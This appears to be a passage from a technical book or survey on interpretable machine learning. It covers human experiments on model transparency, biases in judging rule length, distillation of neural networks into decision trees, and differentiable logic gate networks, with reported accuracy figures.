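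In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what price the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how unusual that combination is, so its price was far too high. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the American median. The effect sizes in this table are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

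| Outcome | Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Visible two-feature model against the other three versions | Better by 0.9 | Better by 1.0 |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Visible two-feature model against hidden eight-feature model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment | Visible models against hidden ones | Worse by 0.2 | Worse by 0.3 |

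Transparency therefore gave a large advantage in predicting the model and a smaller disadvantage in correcting it. But showing the weights didn't always improve prediction, since the eight-feature model with visible weights was harder to predict than the other versions, including those with hidden weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the missed errors. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment itself, or people may have anchored, staying close to a number they had already seen. People with a visible model had predicted the model's inflated price more accurately, and their prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

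In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, removed the step of guessing the model's output. The disadvantage returned, at about 0.35 standard deviations, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, results for the visible and hidden models no longer differed significantly. This is consistent with distraction, and such a warning may be a simple remedy.

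The same visible weights had helped the researchers see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would get wrong. An analyst who studies a model in advance may need a different display from a person who uses it on one case after another.

Predicting a model's output is also different from judging the model's quality. In an experiment in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people had to pick the more accurate of two models, and the number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect on their choices.

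### Trusting it appropriately

On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better, on average, to copy the model's price than to adjust it. They did not stay closer to that price when the model was simple and visible, as they should have if such a model encouraged appropriate trust. Yet in the first experiment they reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

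The third experiment used a more sensitive measure called weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*<sub>2</sub> is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the two models, or between predictions supposedly from a hidden model and predictions supposedly from a human expert.

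Self-reported trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people worked out the moves of a decision tree playing Ms. Pac-Man and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Judging whether that trust is appropriate also requires knowing whether people relied on the tree in the right cases.

### Why longer rules can be more convincing

Designers of rule learners usually assume that shorter rules are easier to interpret. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead tested plausibility, meaning how readily a user accepts a rule. They showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that were about equally accurate and mostly covered similar numbers of cases. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the other did so if it had a broad gill, a smooth stalk, one ring and a brown spore print.

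They collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules and calculated the correlation between length and preference, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.37 for mushrooms, based on only ten pairs, and 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, so people tended to prefer the longer rules in these two domains. For traffic accidents and films, it was close to zero. In no domain did people significantly prefer the shorter rules.

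The results of other studies also depend on the subject matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. In another study, 100 students found larger models more comprehensible for data about labour agreements, which they knew something about, but not for data about contact lenses.

One proposed cause is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how typical it seems. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, extra conditions may make a rule resemble people's picture of a poisonous mushroom. Unlike the Linda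 judgment, though, preferring the longer rule is not always a fallacy. Adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule makes it apply to fewer cases, so it is a weaker claim and may well be more reliable.

People may also misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not just the people who belong to both, so a reader might think that each extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with quiz questions that screened out people who made this mistake. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

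A third bias is insensitivity to sample size. In one pair of rules, the short rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and the long one about 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 13 points rather than 3. When participants saw such figures, their preferences correlated with the percentage (0.24) but not with the number of cases. Long rules often fit a few cases very well, so this bias can favour them.

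In *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz adds that people favour conditions they recognise and conditions that belong together. Users liked the rule that a city which has hosted the Summer Olympics has a high quality of life. They disliked a rule based on the number of bands in a city and the number of airlines founded there in 2000, although it also separated the cities well. He suggests that learning algorithms should account for these preferences. He also thinks flat lists of conditions are unnatural and that intermediate concepts could help, but only if each concept is easy to interpret.

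Building these preferences into a learner would make its rules more convincing whether or not they were more accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg raised the same problem about plausible explanations. For example, a refusal notice that copied a whole tree path, including the unnecessary tests, might persuade an applicant more than one that gave only the sufficient reason.

Preferences also vary between readers who understand a model equally well. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read loan and fraud models in four forms. For every form, 92–100% of their answers about a feature's effect were correct. Finance and risk staff chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose points-based forms in 72%.

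### Small models and screened readers

Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned away 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Both sets of results therefore come from people who had already shown that they could use the explanations, and may not hold for people who haven't been screened this way, such as applicants who receive a refusal notice.

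The models were also tiny. The largest rule set had ten lines, not counting definitions, the deepest tree in *Rules or Weights?* had three levels, and the apartment model had eight features. The difference between depths 2 and 3 had no significant effect, which is unsurprising over such a narrow range. If each extra line added 1.1 seconds all the way up to 5,000 lines, a single decision would take about an hour and a half, but we can't tell whether the trend continues from an experiment that stops at ten lines.

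These experiments therefore mainly measure how well people handle the primitives and short combinations of them. Most tasks concerned one case at a time, and none required participants to establish something about every possible input, as the auditor of the 5,000-leaf tree would have to.

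## Decision trees fitted to a trained neural network

The trees that Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed participants were copies of a neural network. A program makes such a copy by running many inputs through the network and fitting a tree to the network's outputs instead of the true outcomes. It then measures the tree's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the network's, on inputs not used in the fitting. A tree with high fidelity can still be inaccurate, because it may copy the network's mistakes.

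The tree can serve as an explanation while the network keeps making the decisions, or it can replace the network.

### Putting questions to the network

Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an early method of this kind, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). TREPAN addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learners, which run out of data as they go down the tree. One of the data sets they used describes 303 heart patients. After four levels of tests, a node has about 19 patients left on average, which is too few to choose a good test.

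A trained network can label any number of new records, so TREPAN generates extra ones. At each node, it generates records that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. It uses at least 1,000 records, real and generated, to choose each test. These are AtLeast tests, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".

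TREPAN expands first the node where the tree has most to gain, which it measures by

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

A node that has 70% fidelity and that 20% of records reach scores 0.06. A node that has 95% fidelity and that 50% of records reach scores 0.025, so the first node takes priority. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 tests to keep the trees readable.

On four data sets, the fidelity of these trees ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. For the heart patients, the network was 84.5% accurate and the TREPAN tree 81.8%, while a tree that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data was only 71.0% accurate. On a DNA task, the TREPAN tree used 10 tests and the C4.5 tree used 155, although TREPAN's 10 tests contained 36 conditions in total.

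### What 90% fidelity means for 1,000 applicants

Rudin argues that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary. If a lender's tree has 90% fidelity, it contradicts the network for about 100 of every 1,000 applicants. The lender can find these 100 by running both models, but has no explanation to offer them. The explanations for the other 900 may also be wrong, as Rudin's rearrest example showed.

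Suppose the network refuses everyone who has missed a payment and ignores income, while the tree refuses everyone with a low income and ignores payments.

| Applicants | Number | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, low income | 260 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Missed payment, sufficient income | 40 | Refuse | Approve |
| No missed payment, low income | 60 | Approve | Refuse |
| No missed payment, sufficient income | 640 | Approve | Approve |

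The tree's fidelity is 90%, but it doesn't show the network's real reason for any applicant's result. Among applicants with a missed payment and a sufficient income, its fidelity is zero.

Fidelity can fall on new applicants even if neither model changes. In this example, the two models agree only because missed payments and low incomes usually go together. If a recession hits well-paid workers, half of the 300 applicants with a missed payment might have a sufficient income. The models would disagree on 150 + 60 = 210 applicants, and fidelity would drop to 79%. A test on last year's applicants can't reveal this, because the models disagree on few of them.

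TREPAN's invented records offer some protection. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, low incomes and missed payments no longer go together in these records, and the income tree would agree with the network on only about 57% of them. TREPAN would therefore be likely to test for missed payments instead. But some invented records describe people who could not exist, and a tree of 15 tests may waste some of its tests on them.

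Rudin's real example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal record, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may not depend on race except through features correlated with it. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. This seems a sensible compromise. The lender could truthfully report that it tends to refuse people with low incomes, as long as it doesn't call low income the reason.

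### Using the tree instead of the network

Rudin's objection no longer applies if the lender switches the network off and lets the tree decide. The tree then shows how each decision was actually made, though it may be less accurate than the network. Frosst and Hinton (2017) took this approach in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. They used the network only to train the tree, a technique called distillation.

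Their main test was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each node *i* of a soft decision tree has a filter $w_i$, a grid with one learned weight for every pixel. The node multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds up the results and a constant $b_i$, and turns the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

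The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β pushes that value closer to 0 or 1. The probability of reaching a leaf, called its path probability, is the product of the probabilities along its path. With β = 1, a sum of 2 at the top node gives a probability of 0.88 for going right. If the next node's sum is −1, the probability of going left there is 0.73, so the leaf this path leads to has a path probability of 0.64. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the model outputs the set from the leaf with the highest path probability.

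CART chooses one test at a time, but here the programmer fixes the size of the tree in advance and gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves together. For each image, it reduces the loss

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

where $P^{\ell}$ is the path probability of leaf ℓ, $Q^{\ell}_k$ is that leaf's probability for digit *k*, and $T_k$ is the target. (This follows Frosst and Hinton's description in words. Their printed formula has an extra logarithm, which would apply to a negative number.) Without a teacher, *T* is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. With one, *T* combines the true label with the network's output probabilities. The target for a badly written 3 might be 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8", so the tree also learns what the image resembles.

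A tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels alone was at most 94.45% accurate. The same kind of tree reached 96.76% when the network's predictions were also used in training, and the network itself reached 99.21%. On the standard set of 10,000 test images, these accuracies correspond to 555, 324 and 79 mistakes. In a second task, recognising capital letters from numerical measurements, distillation from a group of networks raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%. The group was 95.9% accurate, so the distilled tree still made more than four times as many mistakes.

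The tree is also harder to read than its shape suggests, because each test is a weighted sum over all 784 pixels, so a path of eight tests contains 6,272 weights. Displaying each test's weights, or filter, as an image sometimes helps. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom only separated 3s from 8s, and its filter highlighted the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. Filters higher in the tree separate whole groups of digits, and there may be no simple description of what each one detects.

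The filters along the path to the most probable leaf don't always fully explain a classification, although Frosst and Hinton say they do. Suppose the top node gives a probability of 0.55 to the left branch and 0.45 to the right. If the left node splits evenly, its two leaves get 0.275 each. If the right node gives 90% to one of its leaves, that leaf gets 0.405 and is the most probable, even though it is on the less probable branch. To see why, a reader also needs the left node's filter, which isn't on the path to that leaf. The problem shrinks as the probabilities at each node get closer to 0 or 1.

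### Turning only the last layer into a tree

*NBDT* ("neural-backed decision tree"; Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of the loss in accuracy by converting only the last layer of the network into a tree. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer has a list of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and computes the class's score by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

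Wan and colleagues built a tree by pairing classes with similar weights, then pairing the pairs, and so on up to a single top node. Each branch gets the average weights of all the classes below it. At every node, the model compares the branches' scores and converts them into probabilities, and it predicts the class with the highest path probability. They also trained the network further, with an extra loss that penalizes wrong decisions in the tree.

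| Data set | Classes | Original network | Neural-backed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.23% | 76.60% |

The small gains over the original networks probably come from the extra training rather than the tree. After the same training, the TinyImageNet network was 68.51% accurate with its ordinary last layer, slightly more accurate than with the tree.

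The nodes get their names from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general. A node above "cat" and "dog", for example, is named "mammal", the most specific category that covers both. The name describes the classes below the node, but may not describe what the node responds to. Wan and colleagues therefore tested some names with pictures of things that were not in the network's training data. In one model, the animal–vehicle node sent 74.8% of these pictures to the correct side. The model classified most pictures of seashores as vehicles, largely ships, apparently because of the water.

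In the CIFAR10 tree, the "animal" score is the mean of the network's scores for bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse, since averaging the weights also averages the scores. The tree shows how the final scores combine, but not how the network got from pixels to a score for "cat", because everything before the last layer remains opaque.

Wan and colleagues also asked people to find the one misclassified image among three. People gave 237 correct answers out of 600 when shown all of the tree's decisions except the last, and 87 when shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced the network. Guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the tree helped only a little, although Wan and colleagues present the result as a nearly threefold improvement over saliency maps.

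In another survey, people classified very blurred images with the help of two conflicting predictions, one from the tree and one from the original network with a saliency map. They followed the tree in 52% of cases and the original network in 28%. Wan and colleagues count this as greater trust in the tree, but the extra trust was unearned here, because each model was right in exactly 30% of cases.

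### Training a network that a small tree can copy

A network's designers can also train it so that a small tree fits it well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, call this tree regularisation. Their training procedure minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average path length}$$

The second term comes from fitting a tree to the network's current outputs and counting how many tests an input passes through on average. A larger λ makes the network behave more like a small tree.

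Gradient descent requires information about how a tiny change in the weights would affect the path length, which a tree-fitting program can't provide. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. In an artificial task, networks trained with the tree penalty predicted well with an average path length of 10 tests. Networks trained with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights needed paths of more than 25 tests to predict as well.

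They applied the method to hospital records, HIV treatment and speech. Fidelity ranged from 81% to 93% across the twelve prediction tasks. The network still makes the predictions, so Rudin's objection applies in full.

A clinician examined trees that predicted outcomes for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tree that predicted who would need a ventilator made sense to him because its tests all concerned breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital puzzled him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some patients with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue that unrecorded variables had affected the network. But fidelity was lowest on this task, at 81%, so the odd rule might be in the tree but not in the network.

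When a single tree fits the network poorly, the designer can divide the inputs into regions that people understand and encourage the network to resemble a different small tree in each (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*). An explanation then needs several trees, but each has to match the network only in its own region.

### Trees copied from agents that act

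In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. When a tree copies a policy, its fidelity may not reflect how well it performs, because a different action is sometimes just as good, while one bad action at a critical moment can be a disaster. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives two examples from Atari games. A tree that matched its teacher's actions in Road Runner only 54.7% of the time played better than the teacher. A logistic regression, a kind of linear model, matched a Ms. Pac-Man agent 82.9% of the time but played badly.

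*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) fits a decision tree to a trained agent that controls a simulated power grid with 14 substations. The agent relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected inside the substations, choosing from 219 possible actions. The tree has 100 leaves and was fitted to the agent's actions in states where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. In test states, the tree chose the agent's preferred action 78.3% of the time.

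Each model then ran the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks. The tree kept the grid going to the end in 59 episodes and the network in 37. With no action taken, the grid lasted to the end in only 3. One likely reason for the tree's advantage is that the network had not finished learning and still chose actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing the randomness rather than from using a tree.

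The tree explains the network poorly, because the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. It is attractive as a replacement for the network, since engineers already think about switching in terms of connections. It is also simpler than its 100 leaves suggest, because one leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples. However, in one episode the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and its rules might fail when familiar connections occur under unfamiliar loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds, who tested only this one small grid, recommend independent safety checks.

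Other copied policies need far bigger trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. These trees are meant for programs to verify, not for people to read. A proof about such a tree protects the system only if the tree controls it, rather than the original network.

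### An exact tree for every ReLU network

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes how to convert a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent decision tree. The tree tests, for each first-layer unit in turn, whether the unit passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. Given the results, the second layer's sums are also weighted sums of the original inputs, with weights that depend on the path taken through the tree. The tree tests the second-layer units in the same way and continues through the layers until each leaf has a linear formula for the output.

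A network with one input *x* and two ReLU units shows the procedure:

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1) - \text{ReLU}(3 - x)$$

The tests are "is *x* greater than 1?" and "is *x* less than 3?". If only the second answer is yes, *y* = *x* − 3. If both are yes, *y* = 3*x* − 5. If only the first is yes, *y* = 2*x* − 2. The answers can't both be no, so the tree needs three leaves instead of four. The tree is faithful in the behavioural sense because its outputs equal the network's for every input, and in the explanatory sense because its tests match what the units do.

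A network with *d* hidden units can produce a tree with up to $2^d$ leaves. A first layer of 64 units gives $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 billion billion. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that *M* units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves.

Removing impossible paths can make the tree much smaller when there are few inputs. Aytekin trained a small network to compute *y* = *x*² and reduced its tree from 16 leaves to 5. The five remaining formulas made it easy to see that the network had missed the symmetry of the curve and would be inaccurate for large values of *x*. With two inputs, the tests of a 64-unit layer are straight lines in a plane, and 64 lines create at most 2,081 regions, one for each possible combination of test results. With 64 or more inputs, all $2^{64}$ combinations can occur, and even a small MNIST image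 has 784 inputs.

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation of a model would make the original model unnecessary. The exact tree matches its network perfectly, but for most networks it is too large to read or even store. Her argument therefore holds only for explanations short enough to read, and an exact tree is that short only when the network computes something simple.

When a simple tree matches a trained network, looking inside the network may help to find the tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts such a tree in polynomial time, which is faster than the best known methods that use only data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the network's internal values represent the tree's paths in linear form.

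Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extended the exact conversion to more kinds of network and made it faster, but they expect difficulties with image tasks. They also say the trees may be too complex to understand, since every test combines many features, so they use the tree to calculate each feature's importance. The calculation is exact, but "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning, as Shanklin and colleagues showed with their three conflicting criteria.

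## Networks of learned logic gates

The exact tree of a neural network is hard to read partly because every test in it is a weighted sum of many inputs. Each node in a logic gate network applies one Boolean operation to two inputs, so a four-row table describes it completely, and the network has no weighted sums between its layers. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues showed how to train these networks by gradient descent in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). They mainly wanted fast models, since computer chips consist of the same gates, but other researchers have since promoted the networks as interpretable.

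### How gradient descent chooses a gate

Two Boolean inputs can take four combinations of values, and a gate can output true or false for each, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR, as well as two constants and two gates that each pass on one of their inputs. Before training, the program connects each node to two randomly chosen nodes in the previous layer. These connections stay fixed, and training only selects which of the 16 gates each node applies.

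Gradient descent works by making tiny adjustments, and there is no tiny step from AND to OR. Petersen and colleagues therefore replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, and replace each gate with a formula. The formula gives the probability that the gate's output is true if its inputs are independent and true with probabilities *a* and *b*. For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, three of the gates give these values:

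| Gate | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AND | *ab* | 0.45 |
| OR | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.95 |
| XOR | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | 0.50 |

If both inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give the ordinary Boolean answers.

The choice of gate also has to become gradual. Each node has 16 adjustable numbers, $w_0$ to $w_{15}$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, the node's output is the average of all 16 formulas, weighted by these probabilities:

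$$a' = \sum_{i=0}^{15} p_i\, f_i(a, b), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

A node that gives AND a probability of 70%, OR 20% and XOR 10% outputs 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.555 for the inputs above. If a higher output would reduce the network's error on this example, gradient descent moves some of the probability towards OR.

When training ends, each node keeps only its most probable gate. A network that classifies images of digits might have 1,000 output nodes, 100 for each digit. It counts how many nodes in each group are true and picks the digit with the highest count.

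### The network that is trained and the one that runs

Gradient descent trains a "soft" network, where each node outputs a weighted average of gates, but users run a "hard" network, where each node is only its highest-weighted gate. This rounding can change a node's output considerably. Suppose a node gives 40% to AND, 35% to OR and 25% to XOR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. The soft node outputs 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6, which is closer to true than to false. The hard node is an AND gate, so it outputs 0.

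The soft formulas can also be wrong when two inputs depend on each other. If both inputs of an XOR gate carry the same value, its output should always be false. But if that value is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This error disappears once every value in the network is 0 or 1.

The rounding gap is the accuracy lost through rounding. Petersen and colleagues measured a gap of less than 0.1% on the MNIST digits, which was small because most nodes had settled on one gate by the end of training. Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, call the loss "typically small" without giving a figure, and add that rounding sometimes helps by reducing overfitting. A small gap doesn't prove that the original and rounded networks agree on every input, since they could make different mistakes equally often.

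Two training methods should narrow the gap. The straight-through estimator sends the hard output *f* on to the next layer but computes the gradient as if the node had sent the soft output *g*. Later layers therefore learn from the values they will receive after rounding. Yue and Jha adopted it because soft outputs drift towards the average as they pass through many layers, not to narrow the gap. They ranked eight kinds of model by accuracy on 20 data sets, with 1 as the best rank. Their networks' average rank was 2.3 with the estimator and 2.9 without it. Replacing the softmax with a version that adds random noise did not help.

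The other method is annealing, which divides the weights in the softmax by a temperature that falls during training. Suppose two gates have weights of 2 and 1, and the other gates are switched off. The first gate gets 55% of the probability at a temperature of 5 and 73% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1 it gets more than 99.99%, so rounding changes almost nothing. Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression*, found annealing decisive for stable training and high accuracy. Neither of their papers isolates how much of the benefit comes from a smaller rounding gap.

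A printed circuit describes the hard network, which makes the decisions people need explained. It is faithful in both the behavioural and the explanatory sense, because it shows the same gates that the hard network runs. It doesn't describe the soft network, so a large rounding gap would make the model less accurate but would not make the explanation false.

### Reading two learned circuits

A half-adder, one of the simplest useful circuits, adds two bits using an XOR gate and an AND gate that share inputs. XOR gives the units digit of the sum and AND gives the carry, so 1 + 1 becomes 10, which is binary for two. A reader who recognises this pair of gates can treat it as a single adder.

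In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, work done at Google, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained logic gate networks to control grids of cells. Every cell runs the same circuit, which computes its next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. In one experiment, the circuit had to turn random noise on a 16 × 16 grid into a checkerboard with squares of 2 × 2 cells. Each cell stored eight bits, the first of which was its colour. Training compared only the colour with the target, and only after 20 steps, so the circuit could use the other seven bits in any way.

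The learned circuit had 22 gates that did more than pass on an input. After the removal of gates with no connection to the output, the whole rule needed only five. (Google's online drawing of the circuit shows six, but one of them, an AND gate, is redundant.)

A circuit made by hand shows what it takes to understand such a rule. Every cell outside the grid counts as 0, and each cell inside has a bit *h* and a helper bit. At each step, the helper copies the left neighbour's *h*, and *h* becomes the opposite of the left neighbour's helper. Each *h* therefore becomes the opposite of the *h* two cells to its left, which produces vertical stripes two cells wide. Another bit, *v*, and its helper do the same with the neighbour below, producing horizontal stripes. The cell's colour is *h* XOR *v*, which gives the checkerboard. Apart from copying, this takes two NOT gates and one XOR gate, and the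 pattern is complete after 17 steps.

This design explains some of what Miotti and colleagues saw. Their learned pattern also spread from the bottom left to the top right, and their circuit also worked on a grid four times larger when it ran for four times as many steps. But a permanently dead cell in the hand-made version can shift the stripes in the rest of its row, whereas the learned circuit kept such damage from spreading, so the two probably work differently. To understand the learned circuit, someone would have to work out what its bits represent, because training doesn't label them, but this is manageable with five gates.

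Miotti and colleagues also trained a network on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton with a very short rule. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. A cell and its neighbours have only 512 possible states, so the training data included all of them, and the learned circuit matches the rule on every one.

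Yet the learned circuit used 336 of its 3,199 available gates, not counting those that pass on an input. An engineer could do the same with 28. Four full adders (which add three bits with five gates each) and three half-adders, one without its carry, count the live neighbours in 25 gates, and three more gates apply the rule to the count. Each wire in that design has a clear meaning, such as "the units digit of the number of live neighbours". Pruning might shorten the learned circuit too, but the training objective rewards only correct outputs, not parts that somebody could name. Flint described the same problem in programs found by search.

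### Accuracy and the number of gates

Petersen and colleagues tested their networks on small tables and on images. The tables included MONK-2, an artificial puzzle with six attributes, and Adult, which contains census records. The images included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Task | Gates | Accuracy of logic gate network | Accuracy of a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
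| MONK-2 | 72 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Adult | 1,280 | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| MNIST | 48,000 | 97.69% | 97.92% |
| MNIST | 384,000 | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48,000 | 51.27% | 50.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,120,000 | 62.14% | 74.3% |

The last two rows show two different neural networks for comparison. The one that scored 50.79% received the same coarse colours as the small logic network. The one that scored 74.3% had the advantages of full colour, extra training images and a convolutional teacher. Still, going from 1.28 million to 5.12 million gates added only 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

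On MONK-2, the network of 72 gates was much more accurate than the standard tree learner C4.5, which reached 70.4%. On Adult, though, logistic regression was as accurate as the gates.

A convolutional version from 2024 applies the same small trees of gates at every position in an image and combines neighbouring results with OR. According to Yue and Jha's 2025 paper, it reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a model 29 times smaller than the previous state of the art. The large improvement over the first networks' 62.14% suggests that their random wiring limited their accuracy more than the gates did.

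Work on sequences is at an earlier stage. The cellular automata are recurrent, since each step starts from the result of the last, and Miotti and colleagues believe they were the first to train recurrent logic gate networks successfully. Other groups have since built recurrent networks and classifiers for time series. At least one developer has described a small language model that processes text byte by byte and consists entirely of AND gates and inverters. None of this comes close to showing that logic gates could replace the networks behind current chatbots. Training also takes a lot of computation, because each node has to evaluate many formulas instead of one gate.

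### Learning the wiring and the thresholds

In the original networks, a programmer has to turn numbers such as income into yes/no inputs before training, and each node keeps the same two inputs even if they turn out to be useless. Yue and Jha made both the conversion and the choice of inputs learnable for tabular data. Each numerical feature goes to four or six threshold units. During training, a unit with cut-off *b* and slope *s* turns a feature value *x* into σ(*s*(*x* − *b*)), where σ is the sigmoid function from Frosst and Hinton's soft trees. Gradient descent can therefore move an income cut-off in small steps, say from $35,000 to $40,000. After training, a plain yes/no test replaces the sigmoid.

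Each node learns its wiring by taking a weighted average of several possible sources for each of its two inputs, and later keeps only the source with the most weight. Training alternates between hard wiring with soft gates and thresholds, and soft wiring with hard gates and thresholds. To make the search easier, Yue and Jha limit each node to eight possible gates and eight possible sources. The last layer learns which gates vote for which class, and an algebra program then simplifies the formulas.

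They compared the result with seven other methods on 20 data sets. The percentages below are balanced accuracies, which count each class equally regardless of its size.

| Data set | Learned wiring | Fixed wiring | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 88.0% | 83.0% | 78.7% | 85.6% |
| Heart failure | 68.4% | 62.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% |
| COMPAS | 67.6% | 67.1% | 66.6% | 63.7% |
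| Human activity | 87.1% | 81.8% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| Letters | 69.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% | 39.7% |

Networks with learned wiring had the best average rank over all 20 data sets, at 2.3, followed by those with fixed wiring, at 3.9. They did very badly at telling 26 letters apart, though trees did even worse. Yue and Jha suggest that rules may be unsuitable for such data.

These models are also much smaller than the image networks. After simplification, they needed on average between 39 and 422 high-level operations, such as comparisons and additions, which translate to between 256 and about 31,400 operations on a chip's basic gates. The diabetes network needed about 3,200 of these gate-level operations, compared with 667,000 for the neural network and 183 for the decision tree. Many of the 3,200 are used to compare numbers with thresholds, so a reader has far fewer than 3,200 things to look at.

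In 2025, Yue and Jha adapted the method to predict numbers. The final layer multiplies each rule's output by a learned coefficient and adds the results, so the model is partly a linear model whose inputs are logical rules. On 15 data sets, it explained an average of 81.0% of the variation in the target, compared with 85.2% for XGBoost, which combines many trees, and 77.7% for a single decision tree. The logic network used about 29,800 gate operations, XGBoost 625,000 and the tree 1,550. The tree is still a strong alternative for someone who wants a readable model.

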